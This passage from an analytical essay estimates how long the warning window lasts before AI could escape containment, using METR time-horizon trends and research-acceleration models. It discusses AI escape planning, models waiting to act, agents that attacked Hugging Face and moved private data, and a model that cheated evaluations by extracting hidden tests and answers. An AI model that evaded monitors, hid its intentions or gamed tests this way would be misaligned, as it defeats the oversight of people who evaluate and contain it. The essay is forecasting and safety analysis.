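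Commenters disagreed about what these minutes mean for safety. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a human to consider escaping and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model on a long task can do this any number of times. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to plan an escape past good monitors, if the companies are competent and the model has not deliberately underperformed on the test. Both points are fair, but they concern different behaviour. A week-long covert project is 80 times as long as a 30-minute silent horizon, so much of the planning would probably have to appear in writing, whereas deciding to behave well for now takes very little thought. Short silent horizons therefore protect better against a hidden escape plan than against a system that simply waits.

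### Would a less careful system fail first?

The usual reply is that someone else's AI would reveal the misalignment by acting too soon. Barak expects a copy of the same AI to do so. This can be likely even when each agent is very unlikely to act early. If 1,200 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting too soon, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%.

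OpenAI says some of the July agents refused to take part and others tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the agents weren't independent of each other. One paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Copies of one model also share their training, so they may all reach the same conclusion about when to act. If they always do, 1,200 copies are no more likely to reveal themselves early than one.

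Different models from different developers are a better source of early failures. OpenAI expects many outside models, including ones that anybody can download, to match the July agents' abilities soon, and some of their developers will take less care. A carelessly built system is more likely to be caught misbehaving, which makes a window of zero or less considerably less likely for AI as a whole. Catching it helps with the most capable system only if both systems have the same underlying fault and the leading developer accepts this. If that developer's own monitors have found nothing, it can easily conclude that the fault was in its competitor's training. Jordan Taylor, a UK AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that people can usually catch today's AI systems when they deliberately misbehave, but that this may be oversight on "easy-mode".

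## How fast is capability doubling now?

METR's update of 20 November 2026 estimates the doubling time at 3.6 months, the figure used in the running example. Kinniment and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, which implies a window of 12 to 28 months. The estimate is the newest in a series that began in 2025, and the method gets harder to apply as models improve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

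METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work on each task as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people took four hours and nine hours, the task length would be six hours, compared with six and a half for an ordinary average, which gives more weight to the slower person.

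The AI model then gets the same instructions. METR connects it to software that lets it use tools, tests the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in the real test. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

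log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a larger α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the model's time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord works out that AI can do a task 80% of the time about two doublings after it can do it half the time. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the ratio is exactly a quarter, the curve reduces to

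p = h / (h + t)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks, 20% of 160-hour tasks and 2% of year-long ones.

The closing level depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. An AI whose escape attempts fail half the time is likely to be caught, so containment might hold until AI could do year-long tasks with 80% success. That would add two doublings, or about seven months, to the running example. Some plans might need still higher reliability. METR has not tried to measure a 99% horizon, since that would take many more tasks, all of them very short. On the simplified curve, the 99% horizon would be 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

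A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can work unattended for 40 hours. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson repeats.

A model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on 40-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help on only about a third of those tasks.

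A model with a 40-hour horizon cannot do an employee's work for a week. The people METR times start each task with no background, as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long experts take in their own jobs.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR first estimated that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. The revised version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for the year up to August, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.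 He had thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but it had not. He described progress as somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The new estimate of the doubling time was 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November update then added much longer tasks.

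| Published | Basis | Doubling time (months) | Window in the running example (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 7.0 | 40 | 25 |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 | 24 | 9 |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 | 16 | 1 |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | 3.6 | 20 | 5 |

In the table, progress seems to have almost doubled in speed in under two years, partly because METR changed which models and tasks it counted. On the old tasks, leaving out models from before 2023 lowers the doubling time from 196 days to 165. Switching to the new tasks, with largely the same models, lowers it again to 131 days, which shortens the running example's window by about six months.

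The new tasks made the older models look weaker and the newer ones stronger, which steepens the trend. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which it says is natural when an organisation updates its tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall. Even so, a sensible change of tasks can shift a timing estimate based on the trend by more than the whole usable window at 3.6 months.

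It is unclear whether progress sped up between January and November. January's estimate for models since 2023 had a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months), which overlaps about half of November's interval. The 2.9-month estimate for models since 2024 also falls inside November's interval. The seven-month figure falls outside both intervals, so it describes the long-run average and is probably much longer than the current doubling time.

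Comparing two models gives a similar answer. On the January tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is nearly 700 times as long, or 9.4 doublings in 42 months, which is about four and a half months per doubling. This is an average over the whole period, so the pace could have been somewhat faster at the end.

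*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January update, interpreted it as showing tenfold growth a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and could not keep doing so once it made up a sizable share of their computing budgets. November's estimate was also 3.6 months, which gives no sign of a slowdown so far, though one could still come in 2027.

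According to Kinniment and colleagues, AI will reach 200-hour tasks in July 2027 if the trend continues. The simple model gives almost the same date. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, which at 3.6 months each is a little over eight months from the November update. Using the ends of METR's interval for the doubling time gives April 2027 or early November 2027. By the same calculation, AI reaches year-long tasks, and the running example's window closes, around the end of July 2028, with a range from November 2027 to March 2029.

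METR's forecast is a simple extrapolation that covers only public models, and the update's title warns that the capabilities it tracks are "getting harder to measure". The range of dates reflects uncertainty about the measured doubling time but not a possible change in the trend, so the real uncertainty is larger. July 2027 is best treated as a date for checking the trend. If the best public models can do only 80-hour tasks by then, the doubling time since November will have been about eight months, and the window will be much longer than 20.

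### Where the measurement strains

To measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model that passes nearly all of them could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the fitted curve would look almost the same in either case.

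The January tasks helped only for a while. They included 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, and with them the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it was very hard to tell capability levels apart near the top of the range. METR's warning about results above 16 hours came in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

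METR then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard software. In one case, the model hid code in an unfinished submission to reveal what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Exploiting a test to get a high score instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

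METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (nearly six working years). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting every cheat as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on the hardest tasks.

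At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 16 months of progress. At 11.3 hours, the running example's window would still be more than six months from opening. At 270 hours, it would already have been open for about ten months, with about ten months remaining.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is reasonable for judging one model, but if METR uses the trend to decide which reading of a new model is plausible, that reading isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR writes that they were checking for confidential information and that their review changed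 none of METR's conclusions.

The more a model cheats, the less accurately its score measures its ability, and METR can correct only for cheating that it detects. If a later model cheats as often but hides it better, METR will count those attempts as successes and overestimate the model's time horizon. METR was somewhat reassured by how overtly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also notice more serious problems. It said that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour might worry it more.

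### The trend as a clock

Even so, few measures of AI have as long a record as this one, which begins in 2019. Fithian points out that METR calculates each model's time horizon without using its release date, so the exponential trend comes from the data rather than the method. The choice of success rate also made almost no difference to the pace. Ord notes that in METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

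Hours of human work are also a useful unit because they have no upper limit and allow comparisons between very different tasks. A coding test score can't rise above 100%, and a score of 70% means little to anyone who has not seen the test. Hours also suit questions about containment, because people can picture how much work is in a plan that would take a skilled person a month, but nobody knows what test score would correspond to it.

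METR's measurements also stayed fairly consistent when it moved to new testing software in January. It ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new software, and their time horizons changed by about a third at most, in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals about two months of progress, which is small compared with the effect of the scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol.

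METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because growth that will eventually slow looks exponential at first. With no sign of slowing yet, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular plateau, but it isn't evidence that growth won't level off before AI can do year-long tasks.

Critics' most basic objection is that the tasks are too clean. Each has complete instructions and an answer that software can check, whereas ordinary work has unclear aims, missing information and colleagues who want different things. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness, meaning features that resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no tested model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

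METR accepts much of this. In its explanation of the measure, it gives the use of clean tasks as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, and it reports that performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic instead of automatic. It replies that time horizons have also grown exponentially in other domains, from different starting levels. This defends the doubling time better than the horizons themselves, because if AI's horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on clean work, both double at the same pace.

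The objection would be more serious if the gap between benchmarks and real use were growing, because capability would then be doubling more slowly in real use than in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing and estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those that OpenAI records on its own research work.

Human completion times are another weak point. For 29% of the January tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure, according to Fithian. The measured times also leave out failed attempts, and the people who succeed may be unusually quick. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If the error is the same at every task length, the window would open about two months earlier, but its length would not change.

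Measuring long tasks properly is expensive. Four attempts at a 200-hour task would take 800 hours of skilled work, or nearly five months of one person's time. Four attempts at a year-long task would cost four years of salary, and even if all four ran at once, the result would take a year, more than half of a 20-month window. METR or anyone else will therefore almost certainly have to rely on estimated times near the closing level, where the estimates will be least certain and errors will matter most. Experts may be able to estimate the length of a year-long project to within a factor of two, but an error of that size could still move the estimated date of reaching the closing level by up to 3.6 months in either direction.

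How long a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Ord gives the example of simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly but AI systems in 2025 often could not solve. Other tasks would take a person an extremely long time and an AI almost none. METR's tasks avoid many of these extremes because they come mainly from software work, so a regular trend on them may be a poor guide to how soon AI can persuade a guard or notice that a plan has gone wrong.

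The November update contains the best evidence on another complaint, that AI is weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of forecasts of rapid progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

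Reinforcement learning probably explains why models' judgment lags behind their coding. Developers can reward a model thousands of times for code that passes its tests. They can't easily do the same for choosing a good research direction, which may take months or years to prove right. METR has answered the criticism that it tests only what software can score by including tasks that require such judgment, and models' weaker results on them partly support the critics. But METR measured both kinds of task at only one time, so the results don't show how fast judgment is improving.

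The window would probably be longer if AI's judgment lagged behind its software skills. The models that deleted tests and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks with automatic scores, so recognisable failures can appear before judgment improves. An AI would probably need better judgment to stay free for months while people searched for it, because it would have to choose where to hide, whom to deceive and when to do nothing, often without learning for weeks whether it had chosen well. If AI reached year-long horizons on that kind of work two doublings later than on software, the running example's window would last 27 months instead of 20.

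An AI that tries to break into a computer finds out almost at once whether it has succeeded, which makes hacking easy to train with reinforcement learning. If containment can fail through hacking alone, weak judgment in other areas adds little time, and the faster trend on checkable tasks is the right one for estimating how much time there is.

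## Does the answer depend on how capability is measured?

The simple model measures progress in doublings of the time horizon. The same progress would look different if it were measured in exam points or units of computing power. A line that curves steeply upward when plotted in hours becomes straight on a logarithmic scale, and nothing about AI itself makes either scale the correct one.

To say that AI progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, people need an interval scale, on which every step is the same size, as in degrees Celsius. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability is such a scale. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. Lewis thinks people can likewise use measures of AI to rank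 models, but not to say how far apart they are.

Changing the capability scale doesn't change the length of the warning window, as long as the new scale keeps the models in the same order. If someone replaced every time horizon with its logarithm or its square, AI would still pass the opening and closing levels on the same two days. The formula assumes only that each doubling takes the same time, not that each is an equal gain in ability.

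Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of 719 minutes, with Opus 4.5, which has one of 293. If minutes measured ability directly, this one version change would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is absurd, as Lewis intends. The example doesn't undermine the formula, however, because the formula counts the change as only 1.3 doublings.

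The choice of scale affects forecasts, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose AI's time horizon has just risen from 20 hours to 40 in 3.6 months. It will reach 2,000 hours in 20 months if it keeps doubling at that pace, but in 29 years if it keeps adding 20 hours every 3.6 months. Steady addition fits METR's record badly, but a milder slowdown above 40 hours remains possible.

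### What the main measures count

METR can calculate the time horizon for any success rate. At 50%, Opus 4.6's horizon was almost 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, which is nearly five months of progress on the trend of one doubling every 3.6 months. At 80%, it was about 1.4 times as long by Lewis's figures, or less than two months of progress. The models were released two and a half months apart, so progress was either almost twice as fast as the trend or somewhat slower, depending on the success rate, though some of the difference may be noise.

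The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies by model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes, gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, so its 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long, compared with the usual four. At that ratio, requiring 80% success at the closing level would add almost nine months to the window instead of seven.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from about 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. GPT-5 scores 150. The method comes from the statistics of human exams. For a model m and a benchmark b,

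score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI knows the scores and finds the values of the other quantities that fit them best. If α_b is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two are three units apart.

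That distance depends on the choice of a logistic curve as well as the benchmark scores. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve affects the details more than the broad trend. Equal steps on the index may still represent unequal practical gains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that a moderate recent rise in ECI brought a large rise in the useful research work AI could do.

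Since September 2024, the leading ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four ECI points. The window in the running example is therefore about 24 points wide. Converting the window into points doesn't make it easier to forecast, because nobody knows what an AI with 24 more points could do to the people guarding it.

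Effective compute measures what goes into a model. If better algorithms let a developer match an old model with a tenth of the computation, the same computers now supply ten times as much effective compute. Ratios are meaningful on this scale, but Lewis points out that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable. A forecaster who used effective compute to estimate the warning window would have to guess how much of it corresponds to each capability level, and those guesses would largely determine the answer.

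Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because people care directly about incomes and jobs. But these measures lag behind the technology, so they are of little use for timing a warning.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Lewis suggests that the two measures may agree because they share an error, so their agreement may not confirm either one.

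Around the time developers began training models to reason step by step, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. If Epoch AI's method doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would look like acceleration.

METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The shortest are single software actions that take a person a few seconds, while the longer ones require many such actions in a row. An AI that gets each action right 90% of the time completes ten in a row only 35% of the time. If its success rate on each action rises to 99%, it completes ten in a row 90% of the time. The same improvement adds nine percentage points on single-action tasks and 55 on ten-action tasks. METR's trend bends upward at about the point where the tasks change from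 single actions to sequences.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since sharper benchmarks are also compatible with real acceleration. Even if he is right, the current doubling time need not be any longer. METR's January estimate for models released since 2024 was 2.9 months, and it leaves out most of the period before the bend. His argument does more to weaken the case for further acceleration, because it makes the apparent speedup in 2024 weaker evidence that doubling times will keep shrinking.

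### How evenly does human time convert into difficulty?

METR's method assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their October 2026 reanalysis. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. They split the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

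On the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, a model's horizon can grow from 4 minutes to 15, almost two doublings on METR's chart, while its chance of success barely changes at any task length.

For the strongest models, the flexible curve and the straight line give almost the same results, so the reanalysis doesn't undermine recent measurements. The reanalysis matters more for the forecast, because METR's public tasks stop at about 30 hours and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relationship to stay straight beyond that. A second flat stretch would be dangerous because steadily improving AI would cross it very quickly.

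The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes covers a factor of 15, or 3.9 doublings. If a flat stretch of the same width lay between 40 and 2,000 hours, and AI crossed it almost instantly, only 1.7 doublings would remain. The window would then last six months instead of 20, which is too short for a response that takes 15 months. An unusually steep stretch would lengthen the window. Nobody has enough long tasks to tell which is more likely.

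Outside METR's tasks, too, a task's difficulty for people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long jobs in ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks people found hard, 76% were also hard for the agents, but only 11% of the tasks people found easy were easy for the agents, partly because the agents struggled to read and manipulate what was on the screen. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time people needed for a task poorly predicted whether AI would succeed, across a broad range of economically relevant work.

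### Success on real work

AI companies can measure capability by how often their staff get finished work back from an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates this for the company's own researchers. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without human intervention. (Anthropic's internal index counts the share of research that its model Claude leads under supervision, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.)

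The four OpenAI percentages allow a rough estimate of time horizons on real work. If the typical task lengths in the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is slightly above METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. If both ends of the running example's window were measured on this scale, the window would last 28 months.

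The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of more than a year and a half. Agents became much better at long tasks but apparently gained little reliability on short ones. This result is fragile because the data begin at two hours and the calculation extends the curve well below that. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, that month's 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and the doubling time less than eight months.

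Naam's ratio of 33 between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones uses horizons at an 80% success rate. METR had not measured the horizons he needed, so he estimated them from the models' ECI scores. The same comparison for Google gives a ratio of 41.

The internal side of Naam's comparison looks roughly right. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes from the four percentages. The benchmark side is much less certain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with a 90% interval from about 152 to 158. At four points per doubling, that interval alone corresponds to a threefold range in the time horizon. The ratio also depends on the choice of model. Naam gets 33 when he matches each benchmark estimate to the model used inside the company, but the ratio for OpenAI rises to 133 when he uses his estimate for the frontier on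 1 September.

Some of the gap probably arises because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR times people who are new to a project, and Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, OpenAI might record a ten-hour METR task as one hour. That could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about 3.3. The effect should be smaller on long tasks, since newcomers have time to learn the project as they work.

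Critics have also suggested to Naam that some of the delegated tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks would distort the 80% horizon in particular. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the simplified curve p = h / (h + t), that cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter, even though the agent is no less capable. METR's tasks have less of this problem, because people completed most of them.

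Another problem with Naam's claim that the gap is growing is that researchers change which tasks they delegate. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to treat its figures as a pure measure of capability. Between August and mid-October, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the combined success rate would be 52%. If monitoring made up three quarters of the tasks, the rate would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved.

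The bias can also run the other way, because people may give agents harder work as they improve, which holds the success rate down and makes progress look slower than it is. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's length ranges correct for part of this change, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate would raise the success rate. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

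One remedy is to keep the task the same and change only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A single task is weak evidence about research in general, but repeating the experiment with each new model would show a trend that isn't distorted by changes in delegation.

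### Mixing two scales

Someone might take the opening level from METR's chart and the closing level from a company's records, which use different scales. If benchmark horizons really are 33 times as long as those on real work, the two scales are about 5 doublings (log₂ 33) apart, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table shows how this affects the running example, assuming the ratio stays at 33 and horizons on both scales double every 3.6 months.

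| Scale for the opening level (40 hours) | Scale for the closing level (2,000 hours) | Doublings | Window (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Benchmarks | 5.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Real work | Real work | 5.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Benchmarks | Real work | 10.7 | 38 | 23 |
| Real work | Benchmarks | 0.6 | 2 | −13 |

Measuring both levels by real work delays the whole window by 18 months without changing its length. Measuring them on different scales almost doubles the window or nearly eliminates it. The running example uses 50% horizons, for which the gap is probably somewhat smaller. Comparing OpenAI's 2.2 hours with the reported working week for GPT-6 Astra gives a ratio of about 18, which would move the answer by 15 months.

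Measuring the two levels on different scales can be right if failure and escape depend on different kinds of work. If recognisable failures appear on automatically scored tasks but staying free takes months of untidy work, the window would last about 38 months. If hacking alone were enough to escape, both levels would belong on the benchmark scale and the window would last 20 months.

The two-month window is more plausible than it looks. It would require people to ignore misbehaviour in tests and recognise misalignment only when it caused trouble in ordinary work, while the skills needed to defeat containment kept improving at the pace measured on benchmarks. Some people already discount test failures as artificial. If those people decide when to act, the start of the window depends on AI capability in real work, however early misalignment appeared in tests.

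## How much does AI-assisted research shorten the window?

The windows calculated so far assume a constant doubling time. But developers use their newest systems to help build the next ones, and a system that can do a week of expert work helps more than one that can do an hour. If that help grows during the window, later doublings take less time than earlier ones. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses because AI systems help with the research.

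### Two ways to model acceleration

The simpler method is to assume that each doubling takes a fixed fraction s less time than the one before. The first takes T months, the second T(1 − s), the third T(1 − s)², and so on. Adding up N of them gives

W = T × (1 − (1 − s)^N) / s

In the running example, T is 3.6 months and N is 5.6, so s = 10% gives the 16-month window mentioned earlier, of which one month is usable. The sixth doubling would take 2.1 months instead of 3.6. The usable window disappears when s reaches about 13%.

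For any s above zero, infinitely many doublings fit into T/s months, which is 36 months if s is 10%. An infinite time horizon can make sense, since an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no length at which it failed half the time. But the formula is no use for predicting when such an AI would arrive, because lowering s from 10% to 5% moves the date from three years away to six.

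The second method starts from the pace of research. Suppose progress runs M times as fast at the end of the window as at the start, and the pace rises by the same factor with each doubling. After n doublings, the pace is M^(n/N) times the original, so each small step takes a correspondingly smaller share of its original time. Adding up the steps gives

W = N × T × (1 − 1/M) / ln M

where ln is the natural logarithm. At M = 5, the window lasts about 10 months, and the correction comes five months too late.

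The two formulas describe almost the same process. At M = 5, each doubling raises the pace by about a third, so the next one takes about a quarter less time. The second formula gives slightly shorter windows because the pace starts to rise immediately, while the first formula keeps it constant until one doubling is complete.

| Assumption | Final pace relative to the start | Window (months) | Usable window (months) |
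|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1.7 | 16 | 1 |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | 3.1 | 13 | −2 |
| M = 2 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| M = 3 | 3 | 12 | −3 |
| M = 5 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| M = 10 | 10 | 8 | −7 |

Moderate acceleration accounts for most of the shortening. Doubling the pace of research by the end of the window shortens it by more than five months, which is the whole usable window, while going from a fivefold increase to a tenfold one removes only two more. Whether AI will double the current pace within a year or so therefore matters more here than whether it will eventually speed up research ten times or a hundred times.

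### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

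METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

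METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues put the research speed-up at about 1.7.

The 80% figure is much harder for outsiders to check than the 1.9. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but it wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely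 on METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause, which is the claim that matters most to a forecast.

Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that AI progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, without a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could conclude this. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

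Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's published findings that Anthropic has already met it, although Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. OpenAI's test for its highest level is stricter, requiring roughly five times the pace of 2024.

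### Counting the same acceleration twice

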